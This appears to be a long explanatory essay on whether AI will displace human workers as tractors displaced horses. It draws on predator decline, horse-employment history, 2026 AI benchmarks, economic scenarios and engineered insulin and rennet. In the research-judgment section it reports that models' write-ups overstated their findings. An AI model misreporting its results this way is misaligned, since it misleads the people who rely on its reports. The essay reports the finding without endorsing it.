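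Wolves depend on human decisions for their protection, which has already weakened. In June 2025 the European Union moved them into the category that allows regulated hunting, and Sweden has announced plans to halve its wolf population. France has authorized the killing of more than 1,500 wolves since 2014, according to El Español's *El regreso del lobo a Europa sigue en estado "desfavorable"* (2026), and still had 1,082 in the winter of 2024–25. Spain's parliament reopened wolf hunting in 2025 through an amendment to a law on food waste, but in February 2026 its Supreme Court ruled that the authorities may permit the killing of wolves only as a last resort.

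### Comparing humans with animals of low value

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich trace the comparison between humans and animals to the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that people would become "to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler chose animals that people keep and feed, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a wild one. In his "gorilla problem", the survival of gorillas depends on the choices of humans, their more intelligent relatives, and human survival might come to depend on machines in the same way.

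In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) apply the comparison to economics. By AGI they mean a system that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Some hope that such systems would find it more profitable to trade with people than to harm them. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that this hope assumes AGIs would lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and trade with a better partner instead. They add that humans already "eliminate species with low economic value", for instance by clearing a forest to build homes.

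People did not intend all of this loss. Bounties were meant to kill predators, while clearing a forest harmed them as a side effect, and the mixture varies by species. Lions lost habitat, and people also killed many of them to defend themselves and their herds. Sotala and Yampolskiy's example does not depend on intent, since the builders need no grudge against the forest's animals. Intent matters more for recovery, because people who cause harm by accident may stop once they notice it, whereas Wisconsin's voters would have had to stop wanting the wolves gone.

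A second objection is that predators could not bargain, own land or hold office. A wolf pack cannot promise to leave sheep alone in exchange for a valley, so farmers relied on fences and guns. People can make such agreements, and these may matter a great deal as long as the other side has a reason to honor them.

Another difference, according to Boudry and Friederich, is that wolves had no control over how humans developed, while people design AI systems and choose which ones to keep, much as breeders select docile animals. They argue that even fierce commercial competition need not produce selfish machines as long as people do the selecting. They accept that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, so their argument is strongest where humans stay in control.

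The recovery of wolves and tigers also counts against the bleakest version of the analogy. People have spared animals that earn farmers nothing, sometimes at considerable cost. India began protecting its tigers even though it was then one of the poorest countries in the world. In Europe, though, wolves often returned to land that people no longer needed, and people there still argue over how many to allow. The history of predators gives no reason to expect an AI to have similar sympathies by default, so its makers would have to give it them.

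The change in attitudes could also help only species that had not already died out, so it came too late for the mammoth. Wisconsin got its wolves back because Minnesota still had some, and Italy's wolves descend from fewer than 100 survivors.

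## Why did cars and tractors end most work for horses?

Horses, unlike wolves, did work that people valued, and for a long time new machines created more of it. A horse can move about 50 times as much by towing a barge as by pulling a cart, so some observers expected transport to need far fewer horses when the great age of English canal building began around 1750. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that cheaper transport led people to move many more goods, and total demand for horses held steady or grew.

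The steam railway was a closer substitute for horses. In 1831 one coach owner predicted "annihilation", which proved accurate on some routes. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches a day ran in early 1830 and only one in 1833. But horses still took people and goods to and from stations, and trains carried so much that this local work outgrew the long-distance work horses had lost. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

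New farm machinery needed horses to pull it. In the United States, machinery and horse power together raised a farm worker's output between two and a half and twenty times from 1830 to 1895, according to *The Horse and the Tractor* (Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein, 1921). The number of horses and mules rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 21.6 million in 1900, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules*.

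### How engines took over

Horses lost their jobs in towns first. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of how the tractor spread across American farms, cites estimates that the number of horses kept outside farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

Farm horses lasted longer because the first gasoline tractors, in the 1900s, could plow but were too big to weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. Over about 30 years, manufacturers made tractors cheaper and more versatile. The Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced tractor, and in 1922 Henry Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. The Farmall of 1924 could work between the rows and also power the machine it was pulling. Rubber tires, which arrived on new tractors in 1932, made them useful for hauling and for moving between distant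 fields. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses.

Farmers took longer than that to give up horses. In 1940, 53% of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, about 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had only a tractor. This was partly because many farmers did not want to go into debt for a tractor (Southeast AgNet, *From Horsepower to Tractor Power*, 2026). Larger farms, which could spread the cost over more acres, tended to buy first.

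| Census | Horses and mules on farms | Compared with 1920 | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.1 million | 95% | No estimate |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 100% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 75% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 55% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 30% | 88% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 12% | 97% (1960) |

The animal counts come from the USDA and the estimates of pulling power from Olmstead and Rhode. There was no farm census in 1960. From the census peak in 1920, the number of horses and mules had fallen 70% by 1950 and 88% by 1959.

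Other writers give different peaks, mostly because they count different animals. Olmstead and Rhode use yearly estimates, which peak at 26.7 million farm horses and mules in 1918, a year that a ten-yearly census would miss. The number of animals old enough to work (three years and over) peaked later, at 20.7 million in 1923. Horses alone peaked earlier. USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* gives 19.8 million horses in both 1910 and 1920, while the number of mules was still rising in 1925. Yearly figures in The Twentieth Century's *1938* (2013) put the peak for horses at 21.4 million in 1915. Time magazine reported in the 1920s that the country had 23.0 million horses in 1910 and 21.5 million in 1920. These figures seem to include horses in cities, where the decline had already begun.

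The common claim that the horse population fell by 85% by 1960 probably mixes two of these series. Ag Proud's *Historic agricultural data now online* gives 3.1 million horses and mules in 1960, the last year of that statistic. That is about 85% below the 1915 peak for horses alone, but 88% below the 1918 peak for horses and mules together.

### Why a horse stopped paying for its keep

Farmers had to feed their work horses even when there was nothing for them to do, whereas they could stop paying a hired man by laying him off in a slack month. On the Illinois farms in Handschin and colleagues' study, horses worked an average of 928 hours a year, or about 18 hours a week. Feed made up 72% of the cost of keeping them between 1913 and 1918, and the rest went on care, shelter, harness, interest, shoeing and vets. *Horses, tractors and farm equipment*, a study of Iowa farms from the years when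 tractors were spreading, gives a typical upkeep cost of $90 a year, about three-quarters of it for feed.

Olmstead and Rhode's figures can be used to estimate roughly what the same work cost by tractor. In 1955, American farmers spent about $2.2 billion on tractors, including new purchases, fuel and repairs. Their tractors had a total pulling power of 55 million horsepower in 1950 and 86 million in 1960, so each horsepower cost between about $25 and $40 a year. A working horse or mule supplied about one horsepower. A farmer who could use a tractor therefore had no reason to pay more than about $40 a year for a horse's work, but a horse cost $90 a year to keep, including about $67 for feed.

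The comparison is crude because the two figures come from different decades. General prices were higher in 1955, which makes the tractor look more expensive than it was. But many tractors stood idle for much of the year. If each horsepower of tractor did only half as much work as a horse, the price of a horse's worth of work would double to between $50 and $80, still less than the horse's upkeep.

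The price of feed reflected the value of the land that grew it, because a farmer could sell the hay or use the field for wheat. A grown horse needed about three acres of cropland a year for its feed. Handschin and colleagues found that each horse on central Illinois farms worked about 18.6 acres of crops, so it ate the produce of roughly a sixth of that land.

Across the country, feed for horses and mules took up 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. The decline freed 88 million acres, an area about the size of Germany. It also freed most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses and mules had used around 1910, and that pasture went mainly to dairy and beef cattle. In terms of the earlier test for keeping an animal, the tractor reduced the value of the horse's work, while cows could turn the same grass into milk and beef, which people still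 wanted.

### Why it took 40 years

Horses stayed on farms for decades partly because they got cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Tractors also helped lower the price of feed, since they raised harvests and left fewer horses to eat them. Farmers on the Great Plains bought tractors early, and Olmstead and Rhode think this delayed the switch to tractors in the South, because southern farmers could then buy horses and feed for less. In 1930, 27% of farms in the northern plains and neighboring states had a tractor, compared with 2% in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi.

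These falling prices made the tractor's advantage hard to see. *Farm Horse or Tractor Expense Is Same*, a newspaper report on Illinois farm records from 1930 to 1936, gives practically the same average cost per acre for labor, horses and machinery on horse farms and tractor farms. A farmer could reasonably have kept horses at those prices, but horses could match tractors only at prices too low to make breeding them worthwhile.

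Olmstead and Rhode measured the incentive to breed horses by dividing the price of a grown horse by the cost of rearing one. If a colt costs $100 to rear and sells for $80 as an adult, breeding it loses money, but a farmer who already owns an adult horse may as well keep using it as long as its work is worth more than its upkeep. The ratio and the breeding rate both fell sharply in the early 1920s, recovered slightly in the mid-1930s and then fell again.

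The census counts in USDA's tables show the same pattern. From 1920 to 1925, the number of horses under two years old fell by 57%, from 2.53 million to 1.09 million, while the number of older horses fell by only 11%. Most working horses were still being used for work, but their population was about to shrink.

Much of the decline therefore came from farmers breeding fewer horses. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. The share rose after that but never reached half. Slaughter was thus less common than popular accounts suggest, such as Fabius Maximus' *Lessons for us about AI from the horse apocalypse* (2017), which describes ten million plowhorses, many of which "became glue or dog food". Olmstead and Rhode think that farmers' attachment to their animals slowed the change, because many kept their old horses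 after buying a tractor.

Cheaper feed also complicates the simplest explanation of the decline. If the tractor lowered both the value of a horse's work and the cost of its feed, it isn't obvious why the value should have fallen further. Readers raised this under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, and its author suggested that the explanation was the other costs, such as shelter, vets and the farmer's time, which tractors did not reduce. This has some support from a USDA estimate that farmers spent 792 million hours caring for horses in 1944, or nearly 70 hours per animal.

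### Why comparative advantage did not save horses

Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) asked readers, many of them economists, where the theory failed. The tractor was better than the horse at nearly everything, but the theory implies that the horse must still have had a comparative advantage in some task.

Such a task did remain. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre plowed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. If the farmer has three acres to plow, the horse should plow one of them so the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles.

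Whether the farmer should keep the horse depends on what those 10 ton-miles earn. Upkeep of $90 a year is about 25 cents a day. If hauling earns 3 cents a ton-mile after fuel, the horse brings in 30 cents a day, which covers its upkeep. If competition from trucks pushes the rate down to 2 cents, the horse brings in 20 cents and the farmer does better without it. Its comparative advantage in plowing is the same in both cases. Even at 30 cents a day, the horse has to work 300 days a year to cover its upkeep, and the 928 hours that the Illinois horses worked equal only about 93 ten-hour days.

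Real farms divided the work in a similar way, though horses ended up with different tasks. By the late 1950s, the remaining work animals mainly pulled light implements such as planters and cultivators, according to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*. A 1915 tractor sales booklet had predicted that farmers would always have to keep some horses "to do the light jobs". Those jobs did last longest, but they could not support millions of horses.

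In *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the writer Sherrinford gives a different reason, which also underlies the story of conquered Portugal. Ricardo's theory covers only parties that can refuse to trade, and horses could not. A horse's owner took whatever it earned and decided whether to feed it, so the owner got the gains from using it well.

Horses can live in the wild without wages, but they were vulnerable to the tractor because they depended on work for their food and people owned the pasture. If a herd had somehow owned its pasture, it could have gone on grazing while people farmed elsewhere with tractors.

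### From horses to human workers

Wassily Leontief, the economist who had used the horse as a warning to workers, returned to the example several times. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used it to criticize the usual measure of labor productivity, which is output divided by the number of workers. If the harvest stays the same and half the farm horses disappear, output per horse doubles, but the horses don't benefit.

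Leontief explained in 1982 why earlier experience might be a poor guide. Past machines had replaced human muscle, but computers were beginning to take over the functions of the nervous system, in offices as well as factories (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he concluded that people would become less important in production, just as horses had in farming until tractors replaced them all.

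Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* observes that the work of Britain's horses came to be worth less than their feed, while unskilled human workers gained a great deal from industrialization. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how carriages and plows made horses more valuable before cars and tractors replaced them. It argues that machines that could do human work cheaply might push wages below subsistence in the same way, although humans, unlike horses, own capital.

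In 2015, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee asked in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* whether machines would replace human workers as they had replaced horses. They thought this unlikely in the near future, partly because people often want to deal with other people, and they pointed out that humans can own capital and vote.

Some economists rejected the comparison between workers and horses. In 2015, Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth argued that comparative advantage would leave most workers with useful tasks even in a heavily automated economy. The Berkeley economist Delong (2015) replied that their paper "fails to wrestle with the major question". Other sources of power have been reducing the value of human muscle since people domesticated the horse, so the worry is what happens when machines replace the other things people supply. The plowing example shows why Mokyr and colleagues'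 argument is not enough by itself.

In an interview with the Hoover Institution, the historian Matthew Lowenstein, who treats horses as a stand-in for humans, dates the turning point for horses to about 1920. The change still took decades because it needed combine harvesters, trucks and paved roads to farms. Lowenstein is much more pessimistic than Brynjolfsson and McAfee. He argues in a paper that neither trade nor competition between rival AIs would be likely to protect humans, and he recommends thinking about dramatically slowing or halting advanced AI.

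The record of horse numbers supports Lowenstein on opportunity cost, since tens of millions of acres went to other uses within a few decades. It gives less support to the idea of a sudden catastrophe, because farmers reduced their herds slowly, mostly by breeding fewer horses, and owners' fondness for the animals softened the decline. An AI without that fondness might behave differently, but the horse record can't show how.

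These writers largely agree about what happened to horses but disagree about whether AI will affect people as railways affected horses or as tractors did. Early evidence could not have settled whether machines would replace horses, either. In 1900, after 70 years of railways, there were more working horses than ever, and the machines that would replace them were still too clumsy to weed a cornfield.

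### The horses that remain

The number of horses later rose again. A USDA survey counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in the United States at the start of 1999, more than 3.2 million of them on farms. That was more than farms had in 1960, and owners kept almost all of them for recreation. The 2002 farm census found 3.7 million on farms, 19% more than five years earlier, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. The census misses many horses, because it counts those on a property with no other farming only if there are at least five.

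The remaining jobs for horses, in racing, riding and pony rides, tend to require an actual horse. A motorcycle is faster than a racehorse, but it cannot replace one in a horse race. These jobs also depend on people having money to spend on horses they enjoy.

A few farms still use horses in the fields. Rural Heritage's *Case Study of Using Horses* found that the farms it followed spent an average of $8.11 on their horses per hour of fieldwork, not counting the farmer's own time. The farm with the lowest horse expenses grew all its own hay, grain and bedding. Its owners spent almost 90 hours growing and harvesting them, and they baled the hay with a small tractor.

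## Where do people still outperform machines in 2026?

Horses kept the work that tractors did badly, such as weeding between rows of corn, until a machine could do it for less than the horses' feed cost. The work people can still sell also depends on what machines can do and what they cost. An AI system may match a professional and still be too expensive, or do worse work so cheaply that customers accept it. Most tests measure only ability, so cost figures often have to come from other sources.

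### Paid work on a computer

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 paid projects, collected mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the product a professional delivered. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, with a median cost of $200.

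An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by using software, is given a project's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its product with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
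| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from the leaderboard reported in the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). The next best model finished 21.3% of the projects. Better tools explain part of the rise since 2025. In the July tests, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized the work.

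Human evaluators are still necessary. An automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening the model in the right software.

People's remaining edge depends on the kind of task, not simply on its length. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall on tasks that take people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. According to Welingelichte Kringen, agents also struggle when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must be right from every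 side.

The index leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client and some work that is hard to evaluate, such as back-end programming. So the 41% figure does not apply to all remote work, let alone all work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

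### When is the AI cheaper?

Mazeika and colleagues measure cost separately from ability. They calculate how much clients would save across all the projects by using the cheapest acceptable method for each one. A model that does acceptable work but costs more than the freelancer adds nothing to this saving.

Suppose a client doesn't know whether an AI will succeed at a job. An attempt costs c and has a chance p of producing acceptable work, and if it fails, the client hires a freelancer for H. The expected cost of trying the AI first is c + (1 − p) × H, which is less than the cost of hiring the freelancer directly only if c is less than p × H.

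| Freelancer's fee | Most worth paying per AI attempt in July, at 15.8% | Most worth paying per AI attempt in November, at 41.3% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (median project) | $32 | $83 |
| $633 (average project) | $100 | $261 |

In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If each attempt had cost the full $150, trying the AI first would have lost money on both projects in July and saved money only on the larger one by November. Many attempts cost less than that, which strengthens the case for trying the AI first. But the calculation assumes that the client can recognize bad work for free, and a client who has to hire an expert to check it would save less.

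Prices also vary widely between models of similar ability. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on demanding tests. That suits overnight work better than work where a customer is waiting. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison used Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Even so, a person who costs less than one model may cost more than a newer one.

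### Research judgment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose what to investigate, which many people expected to remain a human strength. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model or human expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 experts' attempts on each problem.

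Epoch AI (2026) got a different result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their findings.

The results are compatible, because choosing the next experiment on a given problem is a narrower task than inventing a method. Epoch AI also tested models older than Opus 5.5. Two newer models did better on its task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores cannot show whether they would have invented it.

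Models also have trouble telling which ideas are new. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which teams worked on biology problems with Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, but the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers with little bearing on the problem. This favors having the model search and calculate while a specialist decides what matters. In Jones (2025), *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compares such teams to human-computer teams in chess. He expects them to do best for a time, but predicts that AI alone will eventually be more efficient.

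### Perception and reliability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

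Consistency matters because many jobs repeat the same step. IBTimes UK reports that in a test of financial and spreadsheet analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on each attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). An assistant that accurate is useful to someone who checks its answers, but less useful to a company that wants to do without a checker.

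Bargaining is another weak spot. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* cites results from Vending-Bench, which simulates a vending machine business. By the test makers' comparison, Fable 5.2 paid 40% more for its stock than it needed to. It also treated ordinary complaints as traps. The events were simulated, so its suspicion was partly reasonable, and the result is weak evidence of how it would negotiate with real suppliers.

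The writer Ethan Mollick considers such gaps the main reason to call Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This definition is much easier to meet than one that requires doing all the economically valuable work people do, since it leaves out physical work and dealing with people.

### Robots

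Software for controlling robots improved quickly in 2026. According to Anthropic's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, robots controlled by Fable 5.2 solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture, and the model could do some tasks it hadn't been explicitly trained for. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores of 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2's direct predecessor.

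A person can unscrew a bottle cap almost without fail. A simulated robot's success rate does not account for wear, broken plates, repair time or hourly cost. Suppose a robot costs $60,000, works for 10,000 hours before it wears out, and needs $2 an hour for electricity and maintenance, for a total of $8 an hour. If it works as fast as a person earning $11 an hour to wash dishes, the robot is cheaper. At half the speed, the same work costs $16, and the person keeps the job. These prices are invented, but they show why a robot can do a job in a demonstration long before it is worth buying for a kitchen.

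### How much energy do people and machines use?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and the whole body on roughly 100 watts, or about 2,100 food calories a day. A humanoid robot whose 2-kilowatt-hour battery lasted five hours would draw 400 watts, four times as much as a person, not counting any remote computer that controls it.

For thinking work, whether a person or a machine uses less energy depends on how many tasks share the machine. A server with eight high-end AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts. If one 45-minute task occupied the whole server, it would use 7.5 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a human body for 75 hours. If 50 tasks shared the server, each would use 0.15 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a body for 90 minutes, so the machine would use less energy than a person who needed longer than that to do the task.

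Energy is also a small part of the price of AI. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, even the unshared task would use 75 cents' worth of electricity, against the $26.54 O'Shei reports. Most of the price covers chips, buildings, development and profit. Competition and better hardware could reduce those costs.

Producing energy as food takes more land than producing it as solar electricity. A hectare of wheat yielding eight tonnes a year provides about 30,000 kilowatt-hours of food energy, while a solar farm on the same land could produce well over ten times as much electricity. The land that feeds a 100-watt person could therefore run machines drawing more than 1,000 watts. The brain is energy-efficient, but much of its advantage over machines disappears when they are compared by the land needed to power them.

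### Which jobs are least exposed?

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, tried to map the human advantage across the whole economy. They split 19,281 work tasks from nearly 900 American occupations into 99,157 subtasks. Three language models rated how much time AI could save on each subtask, whether AI could finish it alone, and whether people kept an advantage because the work needed physical presence, personal trust, legal authority or expert judgment that is hard to put into words.

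Dominski and colleagues combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for each occupation's exposure to AI. The average score rose from 12 before chatbots to 45 with AI agents, but the increase was very uneven.

| Occupation | Increase in AI exposure score | Hourly pay (2020 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 64.7 | $38 |
| Proofreaders | 59.2 | $22 |
| Medical transcriptionists | 57.9 | $14 |
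| Housekeeping cleaners | 11.4 | $12 |
| Roofers | 9.5 | $18 |
| Dishwashers | 9.0 | $11 |

The jobs least exposed to AI are mostly physical, and many pay badly. A dishwasher's job is safer from AI than a programmer's but pays less, partly because so many people can wash dishes. Being better than machines at a task protects a worker's job, but pay also depends on how many other people can do the task.

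The scores have weaknesses. AI models assigned them, and although the models largely agreed on which jobs were more exposed, they disagreed about how exposed those jobs were. The scores also show where people are better than machines, which is not the same as where they have a comparative advantage.

Employment figures show modest effects so far. Between early 2023 and early 2026, occupations with larger increases in exposure to AI did not lose significantly more jobs overall. But the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for every 12 points of extra exposure. The fall came mostly from office and customer service work, with little from technical jobs. Unemployment among these young workers did not rise, which suggests employers hired fewer newcomers instead of dismissing staff. Dominski and colleagues do not claim AI caused the change.

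### Anthropic's economic scenarios

If AI takes over desk work first, people may move to the jobs it cannot do. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model this shift up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In their model, employers give each task to labor or capital, whichever does it more cheaply. If a machine costs $3 an hour and a person costs $30, the machine gets every task at which the person produces less than ten times as much per hour.

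The model divides jobs into cognitive ones, such as management, sales and office work, and all others, such as construction. It treats different tasks as complements. Even if AI makes building plans almost free, a house still needs builders, so cheaper plans raise demand for builders.

| By 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

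In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive pay is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs is 34% higher. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to wages, falls from 60% to 45%. Output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, so total wages are about 1.32 × 45 ÷ 60 = 0.99 of what they would have been, assuming the labor share would have stayed at 60%. Almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, even though many manual workers do well.

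Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. When they surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do, the median answers implied something close to the substantial scenario. The model generously assumes that workers who change jobs, such as an office worker who becomes an electrician, immediately earn the full pay of their new occupation.

The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is its most important omission for the long run and largely why it stops at 2030. Manual workers gain so much in the extreme scenario because machines there cannot do physical jobs. If robots could also do construction work for less, builders would lose tasks to machines by the same rule that office workers did.

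### What can today's results show about the long run?

Once a model does a job well and cheaply, people have probably lost their edge at that job for good, because companies can keep using the model. But a failure on these tests in 2026 shows only that the current models, with their current tools, could not do the job.

The speed of improvement is also hard to predict. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about 16-fold in 13 months, doubling roughly every three months. Two more doublings would take it past 100%, so that pace must end soon. The remaining projects may be much harder, or they may depend on one or two skills, such as reading images accurately, in which case better skills would help with all of them at once.

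Fixed lists of tasks also miss work that does not exist yet. Railways, for example, created station deliveries for horses. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and more hours. This demand may last only while clients need people to fit AI into their businesses, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the finding.

The reason people have an edge is a better guide to how long it will last than its current size. An advantage in eyesight or dexterity can disappear with a better model or a cheaper robot. An advantage based on legal authority, such as a rule that only a licensed doctor may sign a prescription, can last however much machines improve, but lawmakers can abolish it quickly.

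## Can engineered organisms replace what living bodies do?

People still wash dishes and fix roofs partly because a human body is cheap to run. It grows from food, heals its own cuts and can switch tasks without new parts, while robots wear out and need technicians. Better robots could remove that advantage. So could synthetic biology, because engineers can now alter living things, which already have these qualities. An organism that grew, healed and worked on command could give an employer much of what a human body provides without the need to pay a person.

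No engineered organism can replace everything an animal's body does. Engineers have so far moved individual functions out of animals' bodies and into microbes or cells in tanks. Some of these changes took about ten years, and others are still unfinished decades after they became technically possible.

### Insulin

Insulin regulates blood sugar, and people with type 1 diabetes die without injections of it. For about 60 years, drug companies extracted it from the pancreases of cattle and pigs killed for meat. According to *Cloning Insulin*, a history by Genentech, the biotechnology company that developed the replacement, making one pound of insulin took 8,000 pounds of glands from 23,500 animals. A person who injects 40 units a day uses about half a gram a year, which would have taken the glands of about 26 animals.

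Genentech's scientists set out to make insulin in bacteria. The hormone has two chains, with a total of 51 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins). The scientists built a gene for each chain by chemically linking short pieces of DNA. They spliced the genes into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy and use, and put the plasmids into harmless *E. coli*, with a separate strain for each chain. The bacteria then made the chains along with their own proteins. The scientists purified the chains and joined them, producing human insulin on August 21, 1978.

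The yield was far too low for commercial sale. Raising it 50-fold took about two more years and a stronger genetic switch to turn on the insulin genes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the product in 1982.

According to *Tattersall's Tales*, 80% of patients with diabetes in England switched to recombinant insulin, which is made by cells carrying a transplanted gene, between 1983 and 1989. Animal insulin lasted longer elsewhere. US manufacturers stopped making beef insulin in 1998 and pork insulin in January 2006, 24 years after the approval of recombinant insulin, according to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Uptake of new antidiabetic medications in three emerging markets* reports that animal insulin fell from 24% of the Brazilian market in 2002 to nothing by 2008, and from 39% of the Chinese market in 2002 to about 11% in 2012.

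A lower price doesn't explain the switch to human insulin. The Los Angeles Times' *Human Insulin Danger Refuted* (1991) reported that human insulin was purer and cheaper to produce. But Fuller's *The impact of biotechnology on the global insulin market* (2025), a history critical of the industry, found that human insulin cost two to three times more than animal insulin when it reached the US market, and that doctors were reluctant to prescribe it. Tattersall saw no overwhelming medical advantage either.

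Genentech's history presents insulin made by engineered bacteria as a response to a coming shortage of animal glands. Fuller cites a US government study that expected no shortage, and gives more weight to a remark by Genentech's co-founder that a first product should have an existing market. Manufacturers decided which kind of insulin to keep making, and patients who preferred the old kind had little choice. An employer could likewise replace a worker whose customers were satisfied.

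### Rennet

Cheese makers traditionally curdled milk with rennet, which they extracted by soaking the stomachs of unweaned calves in salt water. Milk protein floats in tiny clusters, each with a fringe that keeps it from sticking to the others. Rennet's main enzyme, chymosin, cuts off the fringe, so the clusters join up and the milk sets into curd. Rennet became scarce in the 1960s and 1970s as people ate more cheese and farmers slaughtered fewer young calves. Enzymes from molds filled part of the gap, but they could make aged cheese bitter.

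In the early 1980s several laboratories copied the calf's chymosin gene into microbes. They collected messenger RNA, the working copies of genes, from calf stomach cells, converted it back into DNA and inserted the chymosin gene into a bacterium, yeast or mold. The microbe makes an inactive form of the enzyme in a fermentation tank. Acid activates the enzyme, and filters then remove the microbes.

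The FDA accepted the first engineered chymosin in 1990. By common estimates, engineered chymosin was used to make 80% to 90% of the cheese produced in the United States and Britain by about 2008. Calf rennet is still used in some traditional cheeses, such as Parmigiano-Reggiano, whose official rules require it.

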